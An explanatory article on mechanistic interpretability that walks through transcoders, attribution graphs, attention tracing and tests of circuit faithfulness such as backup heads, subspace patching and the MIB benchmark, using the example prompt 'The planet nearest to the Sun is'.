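The earlier example of astronomy, cooking and tennis shows how this can undo superposition. A text about astronomy gave the two neurons activations of (1, 0). An encoder whose rows are the three feature directions turns these into 1, −0.5 and −0.5. The ReLU sets the negative numbers to zero, and the decoder returns 1 × (1, 0), a perfect copy from one active feature. A text about both astronomy and cooking gave activations of (0.5, 0.87). The same encoder activates the right two features, but at 0.5 instead of 1, so the copy is (0.25, 0.43), half the true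 vector.

Real features are less tidy. Neuronpedia, a website that catalogues them, lists one that is active on about 0.155% of tokens. The words it promotes most include "Dallas" and two Dallas sports teams, the Cowboys and the Mavericks, but the German word for "date of birth" ranks just above "Texas". One of the three explanations on the page is "Dallas Cowboys and Texas locations", and another is a vague description of geographic locations and notable individuals.

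### Transcoders

A sparse autoencoder describes what a vector contains, but not how an MLP turned one vector into another. A transcoder has the same structure, but it is trained to predict the MLP's output from the MLP's input, so its features can replace the MLP.

| Network | What it reads | What it approximates |
|---|---|---|
| Sparse autoencoder | one activation vector | the same vector |
| Transcoder | the input of one MLP | the output of that MLP |
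| Cross-layer transcoder | the input of every MLP | the output of every MLP, using features from that layer and all earlier ones |

Ameisen, Lindsey and colleagues (2025), in *Circuit Tracing*, used the cross-layer version. If $\mathbf{x}^{(i)}$ is the residual stream that feeds layer $i$, and $\hat{\mathbf{m}}^{(i)}$ is the approximation of that layer's MLP output, then

$$\mathbf{f}^{(i)} = \text{JumpReLU}\!\left(W_{\text{enc}}^{(i)}\,\mathbf{x}^{(i)}\right), \qquad \hat{\mathbf{m}}^{(i)} = \sum_{i'=1}^{i} W_{\text{dec}}^{(i' \to i)}\,\mathbf{f}^{(i')} .$$

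JumpReLU returns its input unchanged if the input exceeds a threshold, and returns zero otherwise. Each feature reads from one layer but has a separate decoder for every layer it can write to.

This shortens the trace because models often strengthen the same information over many layers. For the prompt "Zagreb:Croatia::Copenhagen:", a graph built from ordinary transcoders contained a path of seven consecutive features that all stood for Copenhagen. The cross-layer version merged them into features in layer 1. Graphs built from cross-layer transcoders also had shorter paths on average, 2.3 steps instead of 3.7.

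But merging features can hide the order of events. In the longer graph, the Copenhagen features activated a Denmark feature, and the two kinds of feature then kept strengthening each other. The shorter graph omits this exchange, though it may well take place in the model. A feature's layer in a cross-layer graph therefore marks only where the replacement starts, and the original network may have needed several layers to perform the same computation.

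Anthropic trained cross-layer transcoders for an 18-layer research model and for Claude 3.5 Haiku, a small commercial model from 2024. The largest one for Haiku had 30 million features, with an average of 235 active per token, and a reconstruction error of 21.7%. One for the research model had 10 million features, with 88 active per token, and an error of about 11.5%. Ameisen and colleagues estimate that training a two-million-feature version for Gemma 2 2B, an open-weight Google model, would take about 210 hours on one H100, a processor common in AI data centres. They estimate 3,844 hours for a five-million-feature version for the nine-billion-weight Gemma 2.

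### From a replacement model to a graph

Ameisen and colleagues built a replacement model by substituting the transcoder's approximations for the MLPs and leaving the attention heads unchanged. On test passages, the largest version for the 18-layer model predicted the same next token as the original half the time. They used only passages where the original was right but less than 80% confident, so that easy words did not inflate the figure. Still, a copy that matches the original only half the time can't be used to explain a particular answer, partly because small errors in early layers grow in later ones.

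They therefore repair the copy separately for each prompt. They run the original model, save its attention weights and the factors by which it rescales the stream, and hold both constant in the copy. At every layer and position, they also add back the difference between the MLP's real output and the approximation. This difference becomes an error node, which influences later nodes but has no inputs in the graph. The repaired copy gives exactly the same scores as the original only because of these corrections, so the match is not evidence that the two compute the answer in the same way.

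With attention and rescaling fixed, everything that happens between two features consists of adding and multiplying by constants. RelP uses a similar simplification for neurons. The graph contains the prompt's token embeddings, the active features, the error nodes and the scores of the likely next tokens. An edge from a source feature $s$ to a target $t$ has the weight

$$A_{s \to t} = f_s\,w_{s \to t},$$

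where $f_s$ is the activation of the source and $w_{s \to t}$ is the change in the target's input for each unit of that activation. To calculate $w_{s \to t}$, one adds up every route from the source to the target through the residual stream and the attention heads, leaving out routes that pass through another feature. The edges arriving at a feature then add up to its input before the threshold.

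### A graph with three nodes

Here is a complete graph for the planet prompt, with invented numbers and a residual stream of only two numbers per position. The first node is a feature for "nearest to the Sun", active at "Sun" with an activation of 3 and a decoder direction of (1, 0.5). An attention head at "is" gives "Sun" half its attention and copies the vector there unchanged.

The second node is a "say Mercury" feature at the word "is", in a later layer. It reads the stream with the encoder (2, 0), has a threshold of 1, and writes along (0, 1). The third node is the logit difference between "Mercury" and "Neptune", which the model computes from the final vector with the weights (0, 2).

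| Edge | Calculation | Weight |
|---|---|---|
| "nearest to the Sun" → "say Mercury" | 3 × 0.5 × (1 × 2 + 0.5 × 0) | 3 |
| "say Mercury" → logit difference | 3 × (0 × 0 + 1 × 2) | 6 |
| "nearest to the Sun" → logit difference | 3 × 0.5 × (1 × 0 + 0.5 × 2) | 1.5 |

The input to "say Mercury" is 3, which is above the threshold, so its activation is also 3. The logit difference is 6 + 1.5 = 7.5, of which 80% comes through "say Mercury" and 20% directly from "nearest to the Sun". Removing "say Mercury" would reduce the difference to 1.5, and removing "nearest to the Sun" would reduce it to 0.

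The threshold limits how far we can extrapolate from these numbers. Suppose we reduced the first feature's activation from 3 to 0.9. Shrinking every edge in proportion would predict a logit difference of 2.25. But the input to "say Mercury" would be 0.9, below its threshold, so that feature would switch off and the difference would be only 0.45.

To rank nodes, Ameisen and colleagues take the absolute value of each edge and divide by the total arriving at the same target. If $P$ is the table of these shares, the influence of every node on every other is

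$$P + P^2 + P^3 + \cdots,$$

where the first term covers direct edges, the second covers paths with two edges, and so on. In the example, "say Mercury" has an influence of 0.8 on the output, and "nearest to the Sun" has 0.2 directly plus 0.8 × 1 through the other feature, or 1 in total. If an error node had supplied one of the three points going into "say Mercury", the first feature's influence would be 0.2 + 0.8 × ⅔ = 0.73. The remaining 0.27 would come from a node that nobody can interpret.

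### Pruning, grouping and testing

A real graph has about a hundred active features at each position and can have millions of edges, even for a short prompt. Pruning keeps the nodes responsible for about 80% of the influence on the output, then keeps the edges among them that carry about 98% of the remaining influence. This typically leaves a tenth of the nodes and one edge in 500. For one prompt about an acronym, the graph had 55 nodes at these thresholds and 236 when less was pruned.

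The researchers next work out what the remaining features mean and group those that play the same role. In a prompt about the fictional "National Digital Analytics Group", three features responded to the word "digital" in different spellings and contexts. Only the word's initial D mattered for the acronym, so the researchers merged the three into one group, or supernode. They did this by hand because none of the automatic methods they tried was good enough.

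Finally, they test the graph on the original model by changing a group's activations, often to the negative of their original values. They keep the attention weights fixed here too, so suppressing a feature almost always weakens the features it feeds directly, as the graph predicts. Effects further along the chain, especially on the model's answer, are therefore more informative.

Over 20 prompts, the influence of one feature on another in the graph had a correlation of 0.72 with the measured effect of removing the first feature. The researchers also made the same change in the original model and in the repaired copy, and compared the results. One layer later, the results had a cosine similarity of about 0.8, where 1 means an identical direction. Many layers later the agreement was much worse, so the graphs are more reliable on short steps than on long chains.

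### Michael Jordan and Dallas

The 18-layer model completes "Fact: Michael Jordan plays the sport of" with "basketball" at 65% confidence. The graph for this prompt has two main paths. One starts at "plays" and "sport" and promotes sports in general. The other starts at the name and promotes basketball while lowering the score of "football". Suppressing the features at the start of either path had a large effect on the answer but a much smaller effect on the other path. This fits the additive account of factual recall, in which the subject and the relation each contribute part of the answer.

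The first step in the second path is harder to interpret. The group for Michael Jordan includes features for other celebrities, and one that responds more strongly to "synergy" than to his name. Ameisen and colleagues describe a complex set of mechanisms at this step. Learned features made the later stages of recall readable but did not explain this lookup, which *Fact Finding* also did not explain.

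Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues (2025) used the same method on Claude 3.5 Haiku in *On the Biology of a Large Language Model*. In their introductory example, the model completes "Fact: the capital of the state containing Dallas is" with "Austin". It could do this by first identifying Texas, or by using a memorised direct link between Dallas and Austin.

In the graph, features for Dallas activate features for Texas, while features for the word "capital" activate a "say a capital" group, which promotes the names of capitals. Together, the Texas and "say a capital" groups promote "Austin". The graph also contains a shortcut from Dallas to "say Austin" that bypasses Texas.

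Suppressing the Dallas features weakened the Texas features but hardly affected "say a capital", and the model named other state capitals. Suppressing "say a capital" made the model give answers that were not capitals. Both results matched the prediction from the graph, which separates the place from the kind of answer.

The researchers then built a second graph for the same prompt with "Oakland" instead of "Dallas", so that the state is California and the answer is "Sacramento". On the Dallas prompt, they suppressed the Texas features and activated the California ones. The model answered "Sacramento", although "Dallas" was still in the text. Similar swaps worked with places that are not US states, but some of these needed a stronger intervention.

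This result would be hard to explain if the model had only memorised that Dallas goes with Austin. The later layers can evidently take any of several places and find its capital. But the swap doesn't measure how much the shortcut contributes when the model runs normally. The researchers pushed the Texas features below zero, which does more than remove them and could have overridden a shortcut that normally matters. When Arora and colleagues repeated the study with neurons in Llama, they also found a Texas step that could change the answer.

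For the planets, the equivalent test would be to replace features for "nearest" with features for "farthest" and see whether the model answered "Neptune". This might be harder than the Texas test, because "nearest to the Sun" is a description rather than a well-known place with its own name, and may not have a feature of its own.

Lindsey and colleagues report that their graphs gave them satisfying insight, by their own judgement, for about a quarter of the prompts they tried. They chose their published examples from these successes, and they say that even those graphs capture only a small fraction of what the model does. A short factual prompt resembles their best cases, so the Mercury prompt may have a better than one in four chance of producing a readable graph, but success is far from certain.

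### What the graph leaves out

The biggest gap, which RelP shares, is that holding attention fixed hides why a head at "is" attended to "Sun" and not another word. In the acronym prompt, "National" had almost no influence on the answer, and Ameisen and colleagues suspect that it mainly affected where the heads attended.

Sometimes the graph doesn't show how the model knew which answer was right. Researchers asked Haiku in what year the Second World War ended, with 1776, 1945 and 1865 as options A, B and C. The graph for the answer "B" mostly led back to the letter B in the list of options.

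Error nodes also leave gaps in the trace. When Ameisen and colleagues gave Haiku a request for malicious software in scrambled spelling, nearly every node on the scrambled words was an error node, so they couldn't tell why the model refused. Training a larger transcoder helps, but perhaps not on the passages that most need it. In 2024 Joshua Engels and colleagues found that larger sparse autoencoders mostly perform poorly on the same passages as smaller ones.

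A transcoder may also split what a reader would consider one feature into several. Ameisen and colleagues wrote twelve prompts that Haiku completes with "during" and looked for a feature that was active on all of them. They found none, because the transcoder had divided "say 'during'" into many narrower features. Larger transcoders split features more. There may likewise be no general "say Mercury" feature, only separate ones for lists of planets, questions about astronomy and so on. A reader who found one of these could easily give it too broad a label.

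Absorption is harder to notice. It occurs when a specific feature replaces a general one in some cases, so the general feature is not active where it should be. Ameisen and colleagues give the example of a feature for US cities other than New York and Los Angeles. In 2024 David Chanin and colleagues studied the effect in features for the first letter of a word, which failed on some words that had their own features. The penalty on active features encourages absorption, since one feature for "Mercury, which is a planet" incurs a smaller penalty than separate features for "Mercury" and "planet". A "planet" feature might then be active for Venus and Neptune but not for Mercury, and someone reading the graph would wrongly conclude that the model had not treated Mercury as a planet.

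The graph also includes only active features, although an inactive one can matter. Haiku has features that lead it to say it can't answer, and features for familiar names suppress them. The researchers found these by comparing a prompt about Michael Jordan with one about an invented "Michael Batkin". The same approach would help with the planets. If "nearest" works partly by suppressing Neptune features, those features would be missing from the "nearest" graph but should appear in the "farthest" one.

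### Tracing where attention looks

Four months after *Circuit Tracing*, Kamath, Ameisen and colleagues (2025), in *Tracing Attention Computation Through Feature Interactions*, proposed a way to fill the attention gap. A head's raw score for reading position $k$ from position $j$ depends on the vectors at both positions. In a standard attention layer it is

$$s_{jk} = \mathbf{x}_j^{\top} W_{QK}\,\mathbf{x}_k ,$$

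where $W_{QK}$ is a matrix belonging to the head. If each vector is roughly a sum of features, with activations $f$ and directions $\mathbf{v}$, the score becomes a sum over pairs of features:

$$s_{jk} \approx \sum_{p}\sum_{q} f_p\,f_q\left(\mathbf{v}_p^{\top} W_{QK}\,\mathbf{v}_q\right).$$

Here $p$ indexes the features at the reading position, and $q$ indexes those at the position it reads from. The exact version also has terms for constants and errors.

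For example, suppose a "nearest" feature at "is" has an activation of 2, a "has planets" feature at "Sun" has an activation of 3, and the head's weight for the pair is 0.5. The pair adds 2 × 3 × 0.5 = 3 to the raw score. If the "farthest" prompt instead had a feature at "is" with the same activation but a weight of 0.1, the pair would add only 0.6. The difference of 2.4 would make the head's attention to "Sun" about $e^{2.4}$, or 11, times as large in the "nearest" prompt, relative to words whose scores are the same in both prompts.

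Researchers also need to know which heads carried a given edge. Between distant layers, information can pass through so many chains of heads that listing them is impractical. Kamath and colleagues avoid this by training sparse autoencoders on the residual stream at every layer, so that each edge crosses one layer and involves no chain of heads. However, edges through the MLPs are then no longer linear, which makes them less reliable on other prompts.

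One of their examples resembles the contrast between "nearest" and "farthest". Haiku completes a French sentence asking for the opposite of "petit" (small) with "grand" (big). As it does so, a limited set of heads turns "small" features into "large" ones. Features for "opposite" at the last position help determine where those heads attend. When the researchers suppressed these features, the model suggested French synonyms of "small" instead.

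The mechanism can also depend on the form of the question. When asked to confirm that a banana is yellow, Haiku answered "Yes", but the researchers found no clear sign that it first recalled the colour and then compared it with the one in the question. Instead, some attention heads attended to "banana" when the stated colour matched, and others when it did not. Replacing "yellow" with "red" only in the information that determines where these heads attend changed the answer to "No". A trace of "Is Mercury the planet nearest to the Sun?" could therefore reveal a different mechanism from a trace of the sentence that the model completes with "Mercury".

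For the question about the war, the new method found heads that attend to options with an active "correct answer" feature, which was active on 1945. Moving that feature to other options changed the answer. Because error nodes hid most of what had activated the feature, Kamath and colleagues could explain how the model selected the option marked as correct, but not how it identified 1945 as the right date. Their method also cannot automatically show why a head did not attend to the other positions, although the positions compete for its attention.

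### Running the Mercury prompt

Readers can try this with *circuit-tracer*, a free software library. Anthropic says Michael Hanna and Mateusz Piotrowski developed it while they were fellows at the company, with Ameisen and Lindsey as mentors. It computes attribution graphs for open-weight models that already have transcoders, displays them in a browser, and lets users change features and see the result. Neuronpedia hosts an online version, as well as replications and extensions by Lindsey, Ameisen and colleagues from Anthropic, EleutherAI, Goodfire, Google DeepMind and the research group Decode.

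A sensible way to trace the planet prompt would be as follows:

1. Choose a model with ready-made transcoders, such as Gemma 2 2B. Check that it completes the "nearest" prompt with "Mercury" and the "farthest" prompt with "Neptune".
2. Compute the graph for "The planet nearest to the Sun is", tracing back from "Mercury".
3. Note how much of the influence comes from error nodes. If it is most of it, there is little point in going on.
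4. Follow the strongest edges backwards, read the texts that activate each feature, and group the features that do the same job.
5. Build the graph for the "farthest" prompt, and set aside features that are about equally active in both.
6. Go back to the "nearest" prompt, suppress the features found only there, and activate those found only in the "farthest" graph, at the matching positions. See whether "Neptune" overtakes "Mercury".

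The location of the features in step 6 would be as interesting as their labels, because it would help show whether the model combines "nearest" with "Sun" at the word "Sun" or at "is". If no swap worked, the cause could be in the error nodes or in attention.

### Automatic descriptions

Reading the graph takes most of the time. A post accompanying *Automated Circuit Interpretation via Probe Prompting* (2025) cites an estimate that an experienced person needs about two hours for one prompt. The paper proposes speeding this up by running extra prompts that test concepts such as "Texas", measuring how each feature responds, and grouping features that behave alike.

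Changing Dallas to Oakland tested how well the findings carry over. About 64% of features transferred to the new prompt, mostly those in early layers (layer 6.3 on average). Features that promote a particular answer were much later (layer 16.4 on average). If the planet prompts follow the same pattern, the "nearest" and "farthest" graphs should share many early features and differ mainly in later layers.

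*ADAG* (2026) automates more of the process and works with neurons instead of learned features. It traces back from the five most likely next tokens and sorts the neurons into groups. Each group gets one description of what drives it and another of how it affects the output. Claude Opus 4.6 then combines the two into a summary. The researchers tested the method on the instruction-trained version of Llama 3.1 8B, using questions about state capitals, like the Dallas one, and a case of harmful medical advice.

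Describing both a unit's causes and its effects is better than labeling it only by the texts that activate it. Ameisen and colleagues found an error in such a label when they studied addition, where they could check every possible input. From example texts, they had thought that one feature represented sums ending in 5, but it actually responded to adding a number ending in 6 to one ending in 9, which is only one way to get such a sum. Facts about planets can't be checked this completely, so a fluent summary from a language model could contain the same kind of mistake without anyone noticing.

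### Models with fewer connections

These methods all try to simplify a network after training. In November 2025, Leo Gao and colleagues at OpenAI instead trained language models to be simple from the start. They forced nearly all the weights to be zero, so that each neuron connects to only a few others.

The resulting circuits can be small enough to follow by hand. A model closing a quotation in Python code must repeat the mark that opened it, single or double. In one of the sparse models, one neuron detects that a token is a quotation mark and another distinguishes the two kinds. An attention head then uses the first signal to find the opening mark and the second to copy its type to the end. On a set of such tasks, the circuits were about 16 times smaller than those in ordinary models that predicted text equally well.

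The sparse models needed 100 to 1,000 times as much computing power as ordinary models of similar ability, both to train and to run. Making the weights sparser also made a model of a given size less capable. Larger models offered a better trade-off between readability and capability, but Gao and colleagues had trouble keeping them readable beyond tens of millions of nonzero weights. Llama 3.1 8B has several hundred times as many weights as that.

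Gao and colleagues also trained their models on Python code, where repeating a quotation mark means following a rule rather than recalling a fact. Researchers do not yet know whether a sparse model would store a fact such as Mercury's position in a few readable neurons or spread it over many. Gao and colleagues also report early experiments that link a sparse model to an existing ordinary one, layer by layer. The sparse model would then be another replacement model, so any trace through it would need testing on the original.

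## Checking whether a trace is right

A trace can be wrong even if its nodes look sensible and lead to "Mercury". It may omit nodes that do the same job as the ones it includes, or describe a process that the model doesn't normally use but that researchers can force it to use. Most of these errors leave a recognisable sign, and researchers have tests for them.

### Backup components

The most direct test of a node is to remove it and see whether the answer changes, but this fails if another node takes over. Wang, Variengien and colleagues (2022) found this in *Interpretability in the Wild* when tracing how GPT-2 small completes the John and Mary sentences. They removed all three heads that copy the right name to the output, but to their surprise the logit difference fell by only 5%, because other heads made up for the loss. Of the eight heads with the most influence after the removal, four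 behaved much like the original three in an ordinary run, but one of the others normally copied "John", the wrong name.

In an invented version for the planet prompt, the logit difference is 6. Node P contributes 4 points and other nodes together contribute 2. Node B, in a later layer, contributes nothing while P is working, but 4 points if P's signal is missing.

| Intervention | P contributes | B contributes | Logit difference |
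|---|---|---|---|
| None | 4 | 0 | 6 |
| Remove P | 0 | 4 | 6 |
| Remove B | 4 | 0 | 6 |
| Remove both | 0 | 0 | 2 |
| Remove P and hold B at its original value | 0 | 0 | 2 |

As with the redundant heads in the section on patching, removing either node alone changes nothing. Removing both shows that the pair matters, but not which node produced the answer in the ordinary run. The last row shows that it was P, because B's original value was zero.

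McGrath, Rahtz and colleagues measured this kind of self-repair on factual prompts in *The Hydra Effect* (2023). They ran 1,209 prompts from CounterFact through a version of Chinchilla with seven billion weights. For each layer, they measured its direct contribution to the top answer's score, then replaced the layer's output with its output from another prompt and measured how far the score fell. For most layers and prompts, the fall was smaller than the direct contribution. One would expect it to be at least as large, since replacing a layer's output can also disrupt later layers that depend on it.

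Part of the explanation was that later attention layers made up for some of the loss. In one example, after the researchers removed the output of attention layer 18, layer 20 contributed much more than before. Late MLPs, which normally lower the score of the leading word, also lowered it less when the attention layer that promoted the word was missing. In the middle layers, these two responses together restored about 70% of the lost contribution. If B replaced 70% of P's contribution in the example above, removing P would lower the logit difference by 1.2 points instead of 4.

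Wang and colleagues suspected that backup heads come from dropout, a training technique that switches off random parts of a network so that it learns to work without them. McGrath and colleagues found self-repair in a model trained without dropout, so dropout can't be the whole explanation. They suggest that training itself may occasionally break components, but describe this as conjecture.

A node whose direct contribution is much larger than the effect of removing it probably has a backup, or is counteracted by other parts of the model that weaken when it is removed. The two numbers are easy to compare, and a trace that includes only one of them could rank its nodes badly.

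### Holding the backups still

Vaidyanathan, Urbaniak and colleagues (2026), in *Slaying the Hydra*, borrow a remedy from the philosophy of causation. Suzy and Billy both throw rocks at a bottle, and Suzy's rock breaks it first. Without her throw, Billy's rock would have broken the bottle anyway, so comparing the outcomes with and without her throw suggests that it made no difference. But if we hold fixed the fact that Billy's rock never hits the bottle, the bottle breaks only if Suzy throws. In the last row of the table, we hold B fixed in the same way.

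On the John and Mary task, the backup heads scored 0.74 and the original copying heads 0.14 when researchers removed each group in the ordinary way. When they removed each group while holding later components at their original values, the original heads scored 1.16 and the backups 0.60.

In a new task, nobody knows in advance which components to hold fixed, so the method averages over random choices. It also removes heads in groups, starting with large groups and moving to smaller ones as it learns which groups matter. This avoids testing every combination, but the gains are modest. Across five tasks and three models, a version with one fixed configuration per model found necessary heads about as well as exact tests of one head at a time. On Llama 3.1 8B it took 14 to 16 minutes instead of 97 on the slowest task. Holding components fixed helped with only one of the three models, Qwen3 1.7B,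 where it made the circuits more specific to their task but less necessary to it. Holding components fixed is a good way to investigate a suspected backup, but the evidence doesn't support using it everywhere.

Another test looks for backups that the circuit has missed. The completeness score described earlier removes the whole circuit from the model. Wang and colleagues instead remove the same set of nodes $K$ from the circuit $C$ and from the full model $M$, then compare the logit differences, written $F$:

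$$\text{incompleteness} = \left|F(C \setminus K) - F(M \setminus K)\right|.$$

A circuit that includes P and the other nodes but not B reproduces the model's full logit difference of 6. When P is removed from both, the circuit's logit difference falls to 2, while the model's stays at 6. The gap of 4 means that something outside the circuit can replace P.

A circuit should pass this test for every possible $K$, but there are far too many to try them all. Wang and colleagues' circuit of 26 heads did well when they removed random sets or whole groups of similar heads. But when they searched for the most damaging set, they found a gap of 3.09, compared with an original logit difference of 3.56. This circuit is one of the most closely studied in any language model, and its task is much simpler than recalling facts, so a claim to have found every node behind "Mercury" would need unusually strong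 evidence.

### Nodes that many tasks need

A node can also pass a removal test too easily. If removing it stops the model from producing any sensible word, it will stop the model from producing "Mercury". Vaidyanathan and colleagues therefore subtract the damage that removal does to other tasks:

$$\text{net} = \min(1, D) - \frac{1}{n}\sum_{j=1}^{n}\max(0, D_j).$$

Here $D$ is the share of the preference for the right answer that disappears on the task under study, and $D_j$ is the same share on the $j$th of $n$ other tasks. For both, 1 means as much damage as replacing all the heads under study. If removing a circuit eliminated 90% of the preference for "Mercury" and an average of 10% on other tasks, its net score would be 0.8. If removing another circuit eliminated 95% and 70%, it would score only 0.25, although its removal would do more damage to the planet answer.

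On Qwen3 1.7B, one version of integrated gradients matched the best methods at finding heads whose removal disabled the task, for four tasks out of five. But its net score was negative on three tasks, meaning that removing the heads harmed the other tasks more than the intended one. It tended to select the same heads for different tasks.

For the planets, a comparison task like "The star nearest to the Sun is" shares part of the computation, so damage there doesn't necessarily mean the trace is wrong. Damage to verb agreement or simple addition would be more worrying.

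### Several routes to the same fact

Backups also exist at an earlier stage of recall, when the model is still processing the subject. Hochman and colleagues wanted to know which layers have to process a subject before the model can state a fact about it. They searched for a minimal path, meaning a set of layers from which none can be removed without losing the answer. One of their examples is "The mother tongue of Angela Merkel is", which the model completes with "German":

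1. Find where the path can end. Take the vectors at the name after some layer and give them unchanged to every later layer. The earliest layer for which the model still answers "German" is the limit.
2. Run the same prompt with "Bill Gates", for which the answer is "English", and save the activations at the name.
3. Feed the embedding of "Angela Merkel" straight into the highest layer that still leads to "German", while the skipped layers receive the activations for Bill Gates. In the example, jumping to layer 5 gives "English", but jumping to layer 4 works.
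4. Repeat from that layer's output. Here the next jump is to layer 8. Stop when the subject needs no more processing.

To look for alternatives, they reran the search without the first step's limit, so the path could use any layer in the model. The table gives the results for the 2,000 facts they tested in each model. Path lengths count the embedding as a layer.

| | Llama 3.1 8B | Qwen3 8B |
|---|---|---|
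| Layers in the model | 32 | 36 |
| Average length of the first path | 5.91 | 7.97 |
| Average layer after which the subject needs no more processing | 4.61 | 7.97 |
| First paths that skip at least one layer | 33.1% | 78.6% |
| Facts with a different alternative path | 80.1% | 82.7% |
| Average length of the alternative path | 9.47 | 10.47 |
| Average layer at which the alternative path ends | 13.93 | 18.06 |

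For most facts, then, several layers have to process the subject, and no single layer retrieves the answer. Most facts also have a second route, longer and deeper than the first. For about a third of the prompts, the researchers could join the beginning of one route to the end of the other and still get the right answer.

The vectors at the end of a path don't always contain everything the model needs. When Llama received these final vectors but had activations for the wrong subject in all the earlier layers, it failed on 44.5% of the facts. Later words in the prompt must have picked up useful information about the subject before the path ended. A trace that marks one layer as the place where the fact becomes available would miss this.

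The main reservation about the alternative paths is that they appear when researchers interfere with the model. Hochman and colleagues acknowledge that the model may not use these paths in a normal run, and that they could be remnants of training. Their depth also depends on the method. When the skipped layers received a copy of the correct subject's most recent vectors instead of activations for the wrong subject, Llama's alternative paths ended nearly four layers later, at layer 17.73 on average, although their length changed little. However, the search tries only a few of the possible combinations, so it probably misses some routes.

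The planet prompt has no good equivalent of Bill Gates as a second subject. Using the activations at "Sun" from the "farthest" prompt instead would show only the layers that process the difference between the two prompts.

### Finding a fact and editing it

If a trace has found where a model stores a fact, changing the weights there should be the best way to change the fact. Meng and colleagues used this reasoning to choose which layers to edit. In 2023 Peter Hase and colleagues tested it, mainly on GPT-J. For each fact, they compared how strongly causal tracing pointed to a layer with how well editing that layer worked, and found almost no relationship. The choice of layer predicted an edit's success far better than the fact's tracing result did.

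Causal tracing could still be right, because it finds activations that carry information about the answer, whereas an edit adds new information that can override the old wherever it enters. Hochman and colleagues' paths suggest that if the subject has to pass through about five layers, an edit could work by altering any necessary step, including one that only converts information from an earlier layer.

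Suppose we edited layer 8 of Llama and the model then named Venus as the planet nearest to the Sun. This would show that layer 8 can affect the answer, but not that "Mercury" had been stored there. A failed edit wouldn't rule out that it was stored there either, because the editing method might not suit that layer.

### Patching part of a vector

Sometimes researchers replace only part of an activation, such as its component along one direction. This is more precise than replacing the whole vector, since a direction might stand for "nearest" and leave everything else alone. But it can also produce an effect through a route that the model wasn't using. Makelov, Lange and Nanda describe how in *Is This the Subspace You Are Looking for?*

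Suppose a layer outputs only two numbers. The first is 1 for "nearest" and −1 for "farthest", but no later layer uses it. The second would raise the score of "Mercury" if it were positive, but it is 0 for both prompts. The vectors are therefore $\mathbf{r}_{\text{near}} = (1, 0)$ and $\mathbf{r}_{\text{far}} = (-1, 0)$, and this layer does not affect the choice between the planets.

Now replace only the component along the diagonal direction $\mathbf{u} = (1, 1)/\sqrt{2}$:

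$$\mathbf{r}_{\text{patched}} = \mathbf{r}_{\text{far}} + \big((\mathbf{r}_{\text{near}} - \mathbf{r}_{\text{far}})\cdot\mathbf{u}\big)\,\mathbf{u} = (-1, 0) + (1, 1) = (0, 1).$$

The second number has risen from 0 to 1, so the model now favours "Mercury". This happened because the diagonal direction turned a difference in the first number, which doesn't affect the model's answer, into a change in the second, which does. The result could mislead the researcher into thinking they had found the direction that distinguishes the two prompts.

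Replacing the whole vector exposes the mistake. The result is (1, 0). The second number is still 0, so the answer doesn't change. It is a warning sign when patching part of a vector changes the answer but patching all of it doesn't. A more exact check is to split the direction into a part that affects later layers and a part that doesn't, then patch only the first. Here that part is (0, 1), and patching it has no effect because the two prompts have the same value along it.

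Makelov, Lange and Nanda found directions like this in the John and Mary task and in factual recall. They also showed that these directions are closely related to a common way of editing facts, which makes a rank-one change to a weight matrix. This gives another reason why an edit can succeed in a layer that doesn't normally supply the fact.

Zhengxuan Wu and colleagues objected in 2024 that the definition of an illusion was too broad, because it would rule out some explanations that everyone would consider good. They attributed the examples found in real models to the way the researchers had trained and evaluated their directions. The objection is a good reason not to reject a trace on this test alone. But comparing a partial patch with a full one takes just one more run, and if the results differ, the trace needs further evidence.

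### When several explanations fit

More than one trace might pass all of these tests. Maxime Méloux and colleagues studied this problem in 2025 using neural networks small enough that they could list every candidate explanation. The networks learned logical functions, such as deciding whether exactly one of two statements is true. The researchers found that several circuits could reproduce a network's behaviour, and that a single circuit could have several interpretations. Starting from a proposed algorithm and looking for it in the network didn't give a unique explanation either, because more than one algorithm matched the network's internal states, and the same algorithm could match different parts of the network.

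Different explanations can produce the same outputs. For example, "A or B, but not both" and "A without B, or B without A" give the same result for every combination of A and B. Looking at the intermediate steps should help distinguish them, since only the first has a step that checks whether both are true. But Méloux and colleagues found that several explanations remained even after they compared internal states, which is more troubling.

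They also discuss whether an explanation needs to be unique. One could accept a trace that correctly predicts what the model will do and how interventions will change it, without claiming that it is the only one that does. Those who want a single explanation could impose stricter criteria or require several kinds of evidence to agree. Some competing explanations may also be more alike than they look, as with the circuits that Bayat Makou and Niu compared.

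Predictions about new prompts help choose between explanations. Wang and colleagues' circuit identifies the right name partly by detecting which name appears twice. They reasoned that repeating the right name as well should confuse the model, so they inserted a sentence such as "Mary had a good day." GPT-2 small then preferred the wrong name in 23.4% of cases, compared with 0.7% for ordinary sentences. When the inserted sentence mentioned John, the name already repeated, the rate was 0.4%, so adding a sentence wasn't enough to cause the errors. The researchers admit that someone could have thought of these prompts without knowing the circuit, but the circuit did predict the direction of the effect.

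The model might have memorised "nearest to the Sun" as a phrase that goes with "Mercury", or it might represent the planets in order of distance and pick the first. Both explanations predict the right answers for "nearest" and "farthest". But if the model uses an ordered list, the nodes involved should also matter for "The second planet from the Sun is", and changing them should move the answer along the list.

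### Results on a shared benchmark

Tracing methods are hard to compare if each study picks its own tasks and tests. *MIB* (2025) introduced the Mechanistic Interpretability Benchmark to provide common ones. One part evaluates circuits, and the other tests whether a method can find where a model represents a particular concept.

For circuits, a method must rank a model's components or connections. The benchmark keeps the highest-ranked ones and replaces the others with their values from a contrast prompt, repeating this for circuits of different sizes, from 0.1% of the model upwards. Two scores summarise faithfulness across these sizes. The circuit performance ratio (CPR) is the area under the faithfulness curve, and higher is better. The circuit–model distance (CMD) is the area between that curve and 1, and lower is better. A circuit that matched the model at every size would have a CPR of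 about 1 and a CMD of 0.

CPR and CMD can give very different impressions of the same circuit. If faithfulness were 0.2 for half the range of sizes and 1.8 for the other half, the CPR would be 1, which looks perfect. But the CMD would be 0.8, because the circuit doesn't behave like the model at any size.

In 2025 three teams entered eight methods in a competition based on the benchmark. *Findings of the BlackboxNLP 2025 Shared Task* (Arad, Belinkov and colleagues, 2025) reports no clear winner and says that the best method depended on the measure. Results also varied with the task. For Llama 3.1 8B, the best CMD was 0.01 on the John and Mary sentences but 0.18 on the harder set of school science questions, where a random ranking scored 0.74.

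In September 2026, Arora, Acharya and colleagues reported in *Matryoshka attribution* that their method ranked first on the benchmark's leaderboard, with an average CPR of 5.6 compared with 1.95 for the next entry. The method learns a single ranking by training it on circuits of many sizes. A score so far above 1 means that the circuits favour the right answer much more strongly than the full model does, perhaps because they leave out components that work against that answer. This could be useful for improving a model, but a circuit meant to explain the model should match the full model's behaviour.

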